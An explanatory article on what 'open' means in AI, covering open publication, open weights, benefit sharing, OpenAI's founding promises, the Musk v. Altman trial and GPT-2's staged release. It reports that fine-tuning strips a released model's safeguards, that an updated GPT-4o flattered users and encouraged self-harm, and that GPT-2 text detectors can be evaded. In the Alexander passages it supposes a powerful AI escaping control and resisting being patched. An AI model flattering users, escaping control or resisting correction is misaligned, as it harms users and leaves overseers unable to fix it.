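# What "open" means in AI development: publishing research, releasing model weights and sharing the benefits

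## Three things called open in AI

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "open" in at least three senses: publishing research so that others can learn from it and check it, releasing models that others can download and change, and spreading the benefits of AI beyond the people who build it. The first practice comes from science, the second follows the example of open source software, and the third comes from ethics and economics. A lab can do any one of these without the others. There is no generally accepted definition of openness, so two people can agree on everything a lab has released and still disagree about whether the lab is open.

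### What an AI system consists of

An AI model starts as a research method, consisting of a design for a neural network and a procedure for training it. Engineers implement the method as training code and run that code on training data, which for a language model is a very large collection of text. The code adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, until the model predicts the text well. The finished weights are saved in a file. A much smaller program, the inference code, loads the file and calculates a response to each input.

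Most people use AI models only through a running service. The developer offers the model through a website or a programming interface (API, a way for other software to send requests), adds standing instructions and content filters, and keeps logs. Some developers also write documentation describing how they built and tested the system.

Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, drew up an inventory of these parts after a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University held for more than 40 researchers and practitioners. A developer can open or close each part separately, and each gives the recipient something different:

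- A published method lets a competent team try the idea on its own data.
- Training code spares that team from guessing at the settings a paper leaves out.
- Training data shows what the model learned from. Researchers have used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages central to the training of language models, to document the hate speech that goes into them.
- Weights let the recipient run the model on private machines, study its internals and train it further (fine-tuning).
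- Documentation helps with all of this, though the reader has to take the developer's word for it.
- A service gives answers. The user sees what goes in and what comes out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, ranks the options for releasing a model in seven steps, from closed to open. Models at the first step are unavailable to outsiders. Next come hosted apps, APIs, APIs that allow fine-tuning, downloadable weights, and weights with data and code under a restrictive licence. At the last step, the developer releases everything without conditions. The scale is useful for comparing releases, but it leaves out publication. Its example of a fully closed model is Google's Flamingo, which was fairly open by the standards of science because the company's researchers described it at length in a paper.

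### Open publication

People have reason to trust a scientific finding when others with no stake in it can examine the evidence and repeat the work. UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, based its Recommendation on Open Science on that norm, reasoning that scrutiny and critique make results more reproducible and so give governments better evidence to act on. Publishing research also lets others build on it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) points out that each advance in network design, up to the transformer behind today's language models, depended on earlier results that anyone could read.

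Open publication shares knowledge of how to do something. An AI lab can publish a training method without posting the weights, just as a chemist can publish a synthesis without shipping anyone the compound. People more often overlook that a lab can also release weights without sharing how to reproduce them. Repeating a training run takes the data and the code, even for someone who has the finished weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit-minded enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists reproducible science among the benefits of open weights but concedes that weights alone do not let anyone reproduce the training from end to end.

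### Open source

In software, openness is a set of permissions. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The foundation calls this "a matter of liberty, not price", so a developer may charge for a free program. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) comes from a rival, more commercial movement but sets nearly the same requirements. An open source licence may not exclude any person, group or field of work, so a licence that bars business use or genetic research does not qualify.

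Both texts require access to source code, which they define as the form of a program that a programmer would prefer to modify. The Open Source Initiative rules out deliberately obscured code and partly processed files, reasoning that people must be able to modify a program easily to improve it.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that scientists also use "open source" to mean that code, data and methods are all public. Many AI releases labelled open source lack the training data or part of the code, so they meet neither the scientists' definition nor the programmers'.

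### Distribution of benefits

The third sense of "open" concerns who ends up better off, regardless of what the developer released. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people who call for AI to be "democratised" may want more people to use it, help build it, share in its profits, or have a say in how society governs it. These goals sometimes conflict, and the paper warns against treating any of them as a matter of access alone.

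Profit is the clearest example of a benefit that an AI firm can share without publishing any code. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposed that AI firms commit in advance to paying out part of any extraordinarily large profits for the common good. A firm that did so would still have to decide who gets the money, a question the proposal left largely to later research. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models when taxes on automation could fund large transfers, and states that its equations cannot settle this question either. The money could go to cash payments, public services or worker ownership. Workers, users and the people whose writing became training data may all have a claim to it, in many countries besides the one that collects the tax.

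A promise to share the benefits of AI is harder to test than the other two kinds of openness. Anyone can read a model's licence, and a rival lab can try to repeat a published experiment, but a promise to benefit everyone can't be tested until somebody says who will receive the benefits and how much they will get.

Releasing a model's weights spreads its benefits to some extent. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) observes that private firms may price their products out of many people's reach and may restrict access to deter imitators. Downloadable weights avoid both problems, but a clinic with neither a suitable computer nor an engineer gains little from them. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that participants in their workshop disagreed over whether openness was an end in itself or a means, and over whether it was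 enough without governance.

### Why weights are not source code

A programmer who wants to change ordinary software opens the source code, finds the relevant lines and edits them. A compiler then turns the source into a form the machine can run, usually in minutes and for almost nothing. Training looks like compilation from a distance, since it also turns something people wrote into something a machine runs:

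weights = train(code, data)

The comparison with software fails in two places. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few recipients could repeat the training even if they had all the code and data. Programmers also can't read the weights to learn what the model will do when, for example, a user asks for medical advice. Researchers have to find out by experiment, and they generally can't reconstruct the code and data from the weights.

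It is therefore unclear which part of an AI system is the "source". Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the dataset should count, or whether the model itself is the form people prefer to modify. There is a good case for the weights, because nearly everyone who adapts a model fine-tunes them. There is also a good case for the data, because if part of it proves fraudulent or a contributor withdraws consent, it is hard to remove that part from a trained model without retraining. The answer seems to depend on the change someone wants to make.

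The people who run these models also disagree about what "open source" requires. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for running models on one's own hardware. Some members insisted that an open source model must come with the data and code needed to rebuild it. Others compared weights to the icons in a computer program, which users may replace with their own, and concluded that open inference code was sufficient. On that view, a system could be open source without including any weights. A more practical group called the source of a language model "economically useless" to people who could never afford to train one, and was grateful for the weights. One researcher categorised the material, which came from a single forum of enthusiasts, so the study is evidence of the range of opinion but not of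 how common each view is. Bodies that adopt a formal test of open source AI, as the Open Source Initiative and the European Union did in 2024, have to choose between such views.

### What follows from releasing weights

Two properties of released weights matter for nearly every later dispute: recipients can modify them, and the developer cannot recall them.

Much of the reason to release a model's weights is to let others modify it. Developers fine-tune open-weight models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. The same access lets users remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, or leave an external content filter switched off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can only make this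 harder. Users can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on benign datasets had this effect.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate the problem of recalling a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had posted the weights for download and the model was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. If a hosting site deletes its copy of the weights, that stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved them can keep and share them. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once others have copies.

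The Free Software Foundation holds that a program is not free if its developer can revoke the licence from users who have done nothing wrong. That permanence protects the user of a text editor, but opponents of releasing powerful model weights see it as a reason for alarm. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune, which limits both the freedom and the danger.

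### Three invented labs

Suppose three labs train equally good models and each calls itself open. Methods Lab publishes its full method but keeps its weights for internal use. Weights Lab posts its weights under a permissive licence but doesn't disclose its method or data. Service Lab releases none of these, but runs a chatbot that the public can use for free. It earns its money from business customers and gives a tenth of its profit to public health programmes.

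| | Who can check the work? | Who can modify the model? | Who can use the model? | Who can profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods Lab** | Any team with the skill, data and computing power to repeat it | Only the lab | Only the lab | The lab, and rivals that build on the idea |
| **Weights Lab** | Anyone can test the finished model; no outsider can check how the lab made it | Anyone with suitable hardware and skill | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone who builds a business on the weights |
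| **Service Lab** | Outsiders can only test the chatbot's answers | Only the lab | Anyone with an internet connection, while the service lasts | The lab, and the programmes it chooses to fund |

No lab is open in every column. Methods Lab has done the most for science, but the public gets nothing from it directly. Service Lab probably reaches the most people, but it can change its terms at any time. Weights Lab gives its users lasting control of a model, though they can't check how it was made.

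The "use" column leaves out cost. Which lab's models are cheaper to use depends on what hardware a person already owns and how heavily they use it. One member of r/LocalLLaMA calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read) at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest API. Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's service.

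The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, fills more of the table. It released its OLMo models with their weights, data, training code and logs, so the first three columns are open to anyone with the equipment. Service Lab would find this hard to copy because, if it posted its weights, other firms could host the same model and charge its business customers less. The health programmes would then receive a tenth of a smaller profit.

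### How other fields use the word

AI borrowed most of its vocabulary of openness from software. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) examines what AI missed by not drawing on other fields. The researchers searched three bibliographic databases for English-language articles from 1980 to 2024 with "open" or "openness" in the title, which returned 555,216 usable abstracts. Removing duplicates and irrelevant entries left 224,123. They sorted these into 80 topics using a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. They then read abstracts from each topic and picked at most two concepts per topic, 98 in all, ranging from open access and open markets to open surgery and open circuits. Finally, they collected at least five scholarly definitions of each concept and looked for common themes.

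They found three kinds of openness. *Interactivity* covers exchange between inside and outside, such as inspecting, reusing or collaborating. *Freedom* covers the removal of obstacles and control. *Inclusiveness* covers fairness, diversity and the spreading of power. These only partly match the three senses of "open" in AI. For example, interactivity includes both the right to reuse, which is central to open source, and the inspection that science relies on.

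The study also separates three ways of defining openness: by the properties of a thing (it comes with documentation), by the actions it allows (anyone may inspect it), or by the effects people hope for (it becomes accountable). Definitions in AI usually list actions. Paris and colleagues object that permission to study a model is of little use to most people, who couldn't study it even if they had every file, and that a model open to inspection may still not be audited. They recommend that a definition state all three.

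According to the paper, discussion of AI stresses access, inspection, reuse, freedom from interference and democratisation, and neglects fairness, diversity and autonomy. This is the judgement of three readers rather than a count, and autonomy is a doubtful entry because the paper also credits open models with making developers more independent. The method can also miss concepts that are rare in academic writing or that scholars discuss mainly in other languages. A firmer observation is that education researchers distinguish openness at different scales (materials, universities and education as a whole) and do not assume that openness at one scale produces it at the next. People in AI mostly ask whether a model is open, and seldom whether the organisation that built it is.

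## OpenAI's founding promise and the 2026 trial over its meaning

OpenAI put "open" in its name before it had a model to release. Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab, with Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Musk later sued over the lab's promises, and *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in April and May 2026. Emails from the litigation show what the founders told each other about openness while promising it to the public.

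### The founding texts

In May 2015, Altman told Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He proposed that someone other than Google develop it first, under a non-profit through which the technology "belongs to the world". He sent a fuller plan on 24 June, and Musk answered, "Agree on all". Under that plan, a foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious. They would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't".

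The founders filed OpenAI's certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December, and California's charity registry has a copy with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate, the corporation's purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The public is to benefit from the results, and OpenAI is to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

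In its launch post three days later, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. It also promised to share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". That day, the journalist Steven Levy published an interview with Altman and Musk in which Altman went further than either document.

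| Text | What it offered | How it was qualified | Which meaning it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, 24 June 2015 | Technology owned by a foundation and used for the good of the world | The founders would keep discussing what to open-source | Distribution of benefits, with open source case by case |
| Certificate of incorporation, 8 December 2015 | To "seek to open source technology" for the public benefit | "When applicable" | Open source, as a means to distributing benefits |
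| Launch post, 11 December 2015 | Papers, blog posts, code and shared patents; AI distributed broadly and evenly | Researchers have encouragement to publish, but no duty | Mainly open publication, with distribution of benefits as the aim |
| Altman to Levy, 11 December 2015 | Anything the group develops "will be available to everyone" | People who adapt the work need not share their changes | Open source |

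The certificate is the only one of the four with the force of a legal charter, and it mentions open source. But its wording is weak. It commits OpenAI only to "seek" to open-source technology "when applicable", and doesn't define when that is or who decides. The launch post is closer to the norms of science, although sharing patents, which gives others permission to use an invention, is an open source idea. Neither document mentions model weights, which later became the main thing people wanted OpenAI to release.

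The drafting history is a reason not to read the launch post as a contract. On 8 December Musk emailed Altman an opening paragraph that described the lab's philosophy as disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible. In the same email he wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Altman kept the phrase about dissemination in his revision, but the published version refers only to AI being distributed.

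An email of 20 November shows that two of the founders, Altman and Musk, did not expect OpenAI to release everything. In it, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. No such rule appears among the article headings of the bylaws that OpenAI filed with California in 2017.

### The objection of that winter

Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his site Slate Star Codex. Levy had asked the founders what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their work, and Altman had replied that many AIs, controlled by many people, would contain him. Alexander thought the founders were guarding against the wrong danger. He worried that nobody would control the first superhuman AI, a concern he took from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

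He argued that open development lets the most careless person capable of building an AI set the pace, and he imagined a race between two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test his for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral wants to finish first and skips the tests, so he wins if they start level. Dr. Good needs a head start, which he might get if the most talented researchers share his worries and join his team. If he posts his findings online, he gives up that head start, and Dr. Amoral can switch on a machine while Dr. Good is still testing.

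Alexander granted that openness would do good if AI improved slowly and obeyed its owners, because it would prevent a monopoly, but he doubted both conditions. He argued that AI could improve quickly because evolution took some twenty million years to get from cow-like minds to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He inferred that the last stretch had needed few new principles and mostly bigger brains. A programmer with an AI as clever as a cow might then pass human level by simulating more neurons. In such a "hard takeoff", there would be hardly any time when everyone could have their own AI.

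He pointed out that AI may be hard to control because computers do what programmers tell them, which is often not what the programmers meant. Even after years of testing, Google Maps still occasionally directed drivers off cliffs. Google can patch a map, but a powerful AI might resist being patched, and tests on a system as intelligent as a cow may reveal little about its superhuman successor.

Alexander also thought the founders overrated the danger of monopoly. Microsoft had dominated computing without taking over the internet, and governments can break up or regulate companies. He argued that a company could overpower a government only in a hard takeoff, where its AI improved too fast for the government to react, and that publishing the research was most dangerous in that same scenario.

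Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that linked to it and asked for his counter-arguments. The email warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Earlier releases of the email had blacked out the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that reprints court exhibits, identifies him as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind. OpenAI's founders had set out to compete with DeepMind, so Hassabis had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

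Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He restated the objection without disputing it, writing that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with overwhelming amounts of hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

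Three weeks after the launch, the research director had settled on "open" as meaning that the benefits of AI would be shared. He treated open publication as a hiring tactic. He gave safety as the reason for ending it and did not mention commercial advantage.

OpenAI's staff said something similar in public at about the same time, if less bluntly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, told an interviewer that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything and that its name was in that sense a misnomer, though it would share by default. Brockman said in January 2016 that only the mission was fixed and that everything else was a tactic. In March, Musk replied "Sounds good" to an answer Brockman planned to give *Wired*, which said that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later, whereas OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research.

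### Testing the premises

The case for secrecy in Sutskever's email is strongest when both of its premises hold, that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and that progress is sudden. If progress is slow, a careless developer can still copy published research, but others have time to notice the trouble and respond. If safety is easy, the careless developer has little reason to skip it.

So far, progress has been gradual. Alexander's example of a hard takeoff was an AI that went in a month from the level of a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis and starting to build a ring around the sun. No jump of that size has happened in the almost eleven years since the essay. Instead, competing labs have released gradually stronger models. Alexander was partly right about the mechanism. Karpathy told Musk in January 2018 that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that progress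 came mostly from computing power, data and infrastructure. But labs had to pay for each tenfold increase in computing power. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year.

*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, an early reply to Alexander, anticipated some of this. It argued that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as resources, and that a system gains knowledge only as fast as it can interact with the world. A secret project would therefore grow slowly and leave traces, and governments under public pressure could detect and stop it. The point about resources has held up well. The rest depends on governments' willingness to act, which is a political forecast. A decade of gradual progress also doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, and Alexander's objection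 was about the approach to superhuman AI.

The premise that safe AI is harder to build has better support, since Casper and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning can undo a released model's safeguards. But a model that doesn't follow instructions is hard to sell. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to do some of the work of controlling AI, though it is much less clear that they have a reason to do all of it.

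Sutskever mentioned hardware, and if only someone with enormous computing power can exploit published research, the likeliest Dr. Amoral is a large company or a state. In the January 2018 email, Karpathy, by then at Tesla, warned that a lab that published without being able to compete might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and run it at scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right". This is a commercial argument for secrecy, but it supports the same policy as the safety argument, so an outsider who sees a lab stop publishing can't easily tell which argument persuaded it.

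### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) was the first long academic treatment of the question. He wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and thanked DeepMind's three founders, among many others, for comments. He usually used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant code promptly into the public domain and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He distinguished this from openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities, and an organisation's goals and plans, and a lab can be more open about some of these than others.

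Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness in the short term. Software and ideas are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, so giving them away spreads their benefits at little cost. In the longer term, a firm that can't profit from its ideas may invest less in finding them. It would still have some incentives, because it learns by doing research, may own something that a new idea makes more valuable, and can hire better people if it lets them publish, as Sutskever argued. Bostrom concluded that a single lab choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress, while a law or norm pushing every lab that way could speed it up or slow it down.

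His long-term analysis has two parts. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. Openness affects both, mainly by making the race between developers closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the lead.

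Suppose the leading lab needs six more months to build and test a control mechanism after the rest of its AI works. It can take that time if it has a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it must give up first place or skip the work. The same applies if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more labs in the race also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each of *n* leading labs independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 19% with two labs and 88% with twenty. Real labs watch and imitate each other, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect.

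A shorter-lived lab of equal talent would not necessarily lose under openness, because openness also changes who can win. In a simple model in one of Bostrom's footnotes, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a team of *n* people has found all of them with probability

(1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*

If *ry* is 0.1, a team of ten is about 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find one idea, but about 13,000 times as likely to find five. Secrecy therefore favours large teams, because each team must find every idea itself. If four of the five ideas are public, a small group has a realistic chance of adding the last. But if computing power is the bottleneck, sharing ideas leaves the advantage with whoever can buy the most hardware. Openness can thus spread power or reinforce existing wealth, depending on whether ideas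 or hardware are scarcer. In 2017 OpenAI concluded that it needed billions of dollars, which suggests that hardware was the scarcer input.

OpenAI's founders hoped that many AIs would keep each other in check. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he doubted that having many AIs would be safe. He argued that labs that share code will build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw, and that having many powerful actors makes it harder to coordinate against a technology that favours attack over defence. A later online essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, applied the race argument to OpenAI itself. It argued that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous, and that publishing results would help create more competitors with less interest in safety.

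Bostrom also saw arguments for openness. Outsiders who can examine a system may be less prone to groupthink than its builders and more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone. Developers who expect a share of the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners. His verdict therefore varied with the kind of openness. He thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good, that openness about goals and governance was generally good, and that openness about capabilities had mixed effects. He considered openness about science and code beneficial at first, but probably harmful in the last stages of AI development from the viewpoint of anyone mainly concerned with the survival of future generations. Someone who gave priority to people alive today might still prefer it, because those people might live to enjoy the benefits of faster progress.

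That suggests starting open and closing later, as Sutskever had proposed in private. Bostrom saw a problem with this plan. One of the main attractions of openness is the assurance that everyone will share in advanced AI, and a lab can't give that assurance if it can stop being open whenever it likes. Papers already published stay public, but they don't guarantee what the lab will do with a much more valuable system. If OpenAI wanted to keep the option of closing, it needed another way to commit itself to sharing the benefits.

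### How the wording changed

An early "About" page, from when OpenAI had a staff of 60, came closest to stating a rule. The lab published at conferences and open-sourced software tools. It would not keep information private "for private benefit", but expected in the long term to create formal processes for withholding technology on safety grounds. This is more precise than the certificate's "when applicable" because it distinguishes acceptable reasons for secrecy from unacceptable ones. It also fits what the lab was doing in 2016, when it released two open source toolkits, Gym and Universe, which researchers used to train and compare AI agents.

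The OpenAI Charter, adopted in April 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It doesn't mention open source. OpenAI said it published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness, and the Charter also addressed his worry about races. If a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help it. Musk, who had recently left the board, replied "Sounds fine" when Altman sent him a draft a week before publication.

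OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax returns. American charities must describe their mission each year, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the wording from the returns for 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It also said it was trying to build AI as part of a larger community, and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It dropped the sentence about community and sharing from its 2018 return.

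That sentence promised openness about plans and capabilities, not papers or code. Plans and capabilities belong to Bostrom's other categories, which concern how much outsiders know about an organisation and what it is about to do. A lab could keep this promise without releasing any models, so safety concerns about releasing technology don't by themselves explain why OpenAI removed the sentence, and OpenAI gave no reason in the return.

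In 2021 OpenAI changed its mission statement from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. It cut the statement for 2024 to one sentence, the Charter's mission, without the earlier lines about wide and even distribution and freedom from the need to make money. Fortune (2026) reported that the statement had always contained the word "safely" until this change. According to Willison, OpenAI added the word only in 2022, though earlier versions mentioned "safe AI technology".

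OpenAI also amended the certificate. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which lawyers, non-profit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed its restructuring, cites amended articles filed on 23 April 2020. It quotes their stated purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and the older rule against private gain. The 2015 certificate did not mention AGI, and its stated purpose was to fund and distribute technology.

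Later accounts often fail to distinguish between the two versions. OpenAI (2025), in a letter to California's attorney general defending its plans, gave the Charter's mission in a section on its founding. When Delaware's attorney general announced terms for the restructuring that October, Delaware News (2025) said that OpenAI was incorporated in 2015 to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". Even the open letter, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its purpose, relied on the amended text. By 2025 the company, a regulator and some of its strongest critics were arguing about who would benefit from AGI and who would control it, and had largely stopped discussing the promise to seek to open-source technology.

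### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk first sued over that promise in a California state court in February 2024 and later took the dispute to federal court. His original complaint described a founding agreement under which OpenAI would open-source its technology, with safety as the only exception, and would not keep it secret for commercial reasons.

OpenAI replied in March 2024 that Musk had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". It quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", but the body of its post ended the quotation from the email just before the clause about recruitment. OpenAI claimed the same merits as the invented Service Lab, arguing that it was fulfilling the mission by making useful tools widely available, including a free service that hundreds of millions of people used.

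The email is good evidence that Musk did not expect OpenAI to publish everything forever. It is weaker evidence that he accepted secrecy for profit, because the only danger Sutskever mentioned was an unsafe AI in the hands of someone unscrupulous. The email was also about what to do as OpenAI got closer to AGI, while much of the later dispute concerned models that OpenAI did not consider to be AGI. The "About" page fits Musk's reading better, because it said OpenAI would not withhold information for private benefit. But in 2018 Musk endorsed Karpathy's warning that open research was helping Google, which is a competitive reason to be less open.

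The private emails have limited legal weight. Not For Private Gain explains that Delaware courts apply the plain meaning of a corporation's articles and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts will consider such evidence if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. "When applicable" is ambiguous enough to allow outside evidence under either rule. But emails between founders are a poor guide to what other donors understood, or what the public was entitled to expect from a charity.

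Musk's record on openness at xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, is mixed. In March 2024, weeks after suing, xAI released the weights of its model Grok-1 under a permissive licence, without the training data or training code. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5 under a licence that restricted their use in training other models, which the Open Source Initiative's definition would not allow. By then xAI was selling access to Grok 4, whose weights it kept. Releasing a model after replacing it gives researchers something to study at little loss to the developer. xAI did not raise its money as a charity, so its practice can't settle what OpenAI promised, but it shows that Musk also found commercial reasons to keep his best model closed.

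Musk began complaining publicly about OpenAI years before he sued. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, he posted on Twitter that this seemed "the opposite of open". In October 2022 he texted Altman about the company's reported $20 billion valuation, calling it "a bait and switch". The law limits how long someone can wait to sue, and a person who has complained publicly about a change will struggle to show that they discovered it later.

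Musk's claims failed in 2026 because he had filed them too late. The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promise, what "when applicable" required, or whether a competitor's advantage was a legitimate reason to withhold research.

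## How OpenAI moved from published models to a paid service

Since 2023 OpenAI has openly given competition as a reason for withholding research. When it delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it mentioned only the danger of misuse. In 2020 it published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but sold access to the model instead of releasing it, partly to raise money. In 2023 it also withheld most of the description of GPT-4.

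### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The full model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a technical paper, a version of the model about a twelfth of the size, and the code for generating text with that smaller version. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

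OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It quoted the Charter's warning that safety concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing, and suggested that this might be an early case. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It hoped to start a discussion among AI researchers about when to withhold results. Biotechnology and computer security researchers had been having that discussion for years.

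At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it switched to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and leaving time to study the effects of each. It also shared the unreleased versions with selected research partners.

| Date (2019) | Parameters in the released version | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The technical paper and code for generating text |
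| May | 355 million | A large collection of GPT-2's outputs and part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for organisations that want to share unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts use those figures.

### How convincing the text was

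Sarah Kreps, of Cornell University, and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe news written by GPT-2. They gave the model the opening of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. In their first experiments, a person picked the most readable results, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles.

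In a follow-up study, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and nobody picked out the best ones. A script removed advertisements and other stray text. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per version through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

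Many readers couldn't follow the logic of the stories, and one complained that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected "fake news", but none wrote that a machine might be the author. Others noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall.

OpenAI took these scores as a reason to release the full model, because it seemed only slightly more convincing than the version people already had. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The argument is weaker when a developer releases a model in stages, because each version makes the next look like a small step. Averages may also be the wrong measure, because a propagandist can discard the bad stories. Nineteen of the 200 people who read the full model's stories gave top marks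 for all three qualities, compared with 14 for the next version down. The study is narrow, because every story began from the same article.

### Detection and actual misuse

OpenAI's best detector was a smaller language model that it had fine-tuned to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. It identified the full model's text about 95% of the time, which would be of limited use to a website where people write most of the posts. If 100 of every 10,000 posts were synthetic and the detector were right about 95% of each kind, it would flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 human ones, so people would have written 84% of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about ten human posts, and that share would fall to 9%. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

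A spammer can also make generated text harder to detect. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and users can choose the rule for picking one. When OpenAI trained a detector on text produced under one rule and tested it on text produced under another, accuracy sometimes fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning GPT-2 also made its text harder to recognise. OpenAI released its detector to help researchers, although it knew people could use it to practise evading detection.

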